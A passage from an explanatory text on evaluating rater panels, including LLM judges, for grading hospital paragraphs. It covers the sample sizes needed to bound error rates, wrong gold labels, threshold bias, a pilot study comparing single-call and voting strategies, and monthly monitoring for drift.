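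A panel whose unanimous verdicts are wrong 3% of the time would still get 100 of them right in a row with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, if all n verdicts are correct, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 verdicts without a mistake, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The panel in the example is unanimous on 62% of paragraphs, so checking 100 unanimous verdicts requires about 160 gold labels.

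Collecting more votes on the same paragraphs does not make up for having too few paragraphs. Nine votes on each of 100 paragraphs allow 8,400 panels of three, but there are still only 100 different texts that might mislead the raters. To estimate the uncertainty, the hospital can resample whole paragraphs, with all their votes, and repeat the calculation each time. Dooskin also reapplies the abstention rule in every resample, so the interval reflects uncertainty about which items the panel would decide.

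The rate of false passes takes the most labels to estimate. If 5% of paragraphs are faulty, a random sample needs about 2,000 paragraphs to include 100 faulty ones. The hospital can instead collect extra faulty paragraphs, measure the error rates on sound and faulty ones separately, and weight the two rates by how common each kind is in practice. It should use real faults where possible, since faults planted for the test may be easier to spot.

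### Wrong gold labels and lucky thresholds

If 2% of gold labels are wrong at random, a panel with a true error rate of 1% will appear to be wrong on about 3% of items. A second expert can recheck the items where the panel and the gold label disagree. But rechecking those items alone can only lower the measured error rate, so the expert should also review a sample of items where the panel and the gold label agree.

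Labels can also be wrong in the same direction as the votes, which makes the raters look better than they are. In Dooskin's web-page data, the model judge agreed slightly more with the full set of labels, many of them unreliable, than with the labels from statistically significant tests. Random errors in the labels would have lowered the agreement. Dooskin attributes the result to conventional ideas about good design shared by the model and the people who recorded the winners. The difference is small, though, and the intervals overlap widely.

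Choosing a threshold after seeing the results creates another bias. With up to nine votes and the same required lead for both verdicts, the hospital can choose among 25 designs, and the one that looks cheapest probably looks that way partly by chance. The last step therefore tests the design on fresh paragraphs. If the hospital changes the threshold in response to that test, it needs another fresh set.

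The fresh set must be large enough to give a clear answer. Dooskin's follow-up on unseen web pages was too small. It needed 140 verdicts, which would have required about 460 tests at its 30% coverage.

### A test of choosing between one call and voting

Feng and colleagues tested whether pilot votes can identify the better strategy for items the judges haven't seen. The two strategies were a single call and a four-vote panel like those in their study of ties. They used eight settings, which combined the same two models (Qwen and Gemma), two temperatures, and two ways of handling ties.

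Feng and colleagues predicted the accuracy of both strategies from recorded calls on 40 items with gold labels. Their method averages over every way of grouping the calls into panels, much like the subset calculation above. They proved that no other unbiased estimate from the same calls has a smaller variance. They chose a strategy for each setting before running both on 120 unseen items.

The chosen strategy was more accurate than the other in all eight settings. The main result covers the five settings where an earlier test had already found a clear difference between the strategies. In those five, the chosen strategy's accuracy was higher by an average of 5.89 percentage points (95% interval 4.48 to 7.30).

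That figure compares the right choice with the wrong one, so it overstates what an operator gains over a sensible default. Across all eight settings, the results were:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Average calls per item |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the pilot | 79.5% | 1.75 |
| Always one call | 78.7% | 1 |
| Always four votes | 76.2% | 4 |

Choosing the number of raters from pilot data was only 0.9 points better than always using one call. The larger benefit was avoiding four-vote panels where they would have made grading worse.

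Those panels did badly partly because half of the settings counted an abstention on a tie as a failure. With the hospital's costs, the best choice in those settings would be different. For Qwen at temperature 1, voting cut wrong verdicts by 12.8 percentage points and raised abstentions by 16.2. If a wrong verdict costs 1, an abstention 0.1 and each of the three extra votes 0.005, the total cost changes by

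−0.128 + 0.1 × 0.162 + 3 × 0.005 = −0.097

per item, so voting is clearly better. The same calculation favours voting for both models at both temperatures. An operator who chose the most accurate strategy first and thought about costs afterwards would pick the wrong one in all four cases.

In a later analysis, Feng and colleagues used only eight pilot calls per item at each temperature, and the resulting choices averaged less than 0.2 points below the better strategy. Covering both answer orders mattered more than the number of calls. Predictions from a single order were less accurate and stopped improving after 16 calls, because calls in one order can't reveal ties caused by the order of the answers.

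### When to repeat the pilot

A pilot's results are specific to the raters and rules it tested. Feng and colleagues also tried the shortcut of using voting whenever a judge's answers varied by more than a set amount. A cutoff set on one model and applied to the other, or set under one tie rule and applied under the other, did worse than the full prediction at every budget, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. A new model version, a reworded prompt or a new group of pharmacists is therefore a good reason to collect new votes.

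The outputs can change too. Suppose a panel passes 95% of sound paragraphs and fails 95% of faulty ones. If 20% of paragraphs are faulty, 17% of the panel's "fail" verdicts are wrong. If a better model reduces the share of faulty paragraphs to 5%, half of the "fail" verdicts are wrong, even though the raters are as good as before. The remaining faults may also be harder to find. When Anand's comparison was limited to ten leading models, differences between models made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four prompt sets.

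The hospital can watch for such changes by having the pharmacist check 100 randomly chosen panel verdicts each month. In the invented pilot, about 6% of the verdicts by three unanimous raters were wrong. If she finds that 15 of the 100 are wrong, the hospital should stop relying on the panel until it has run a new pilot.
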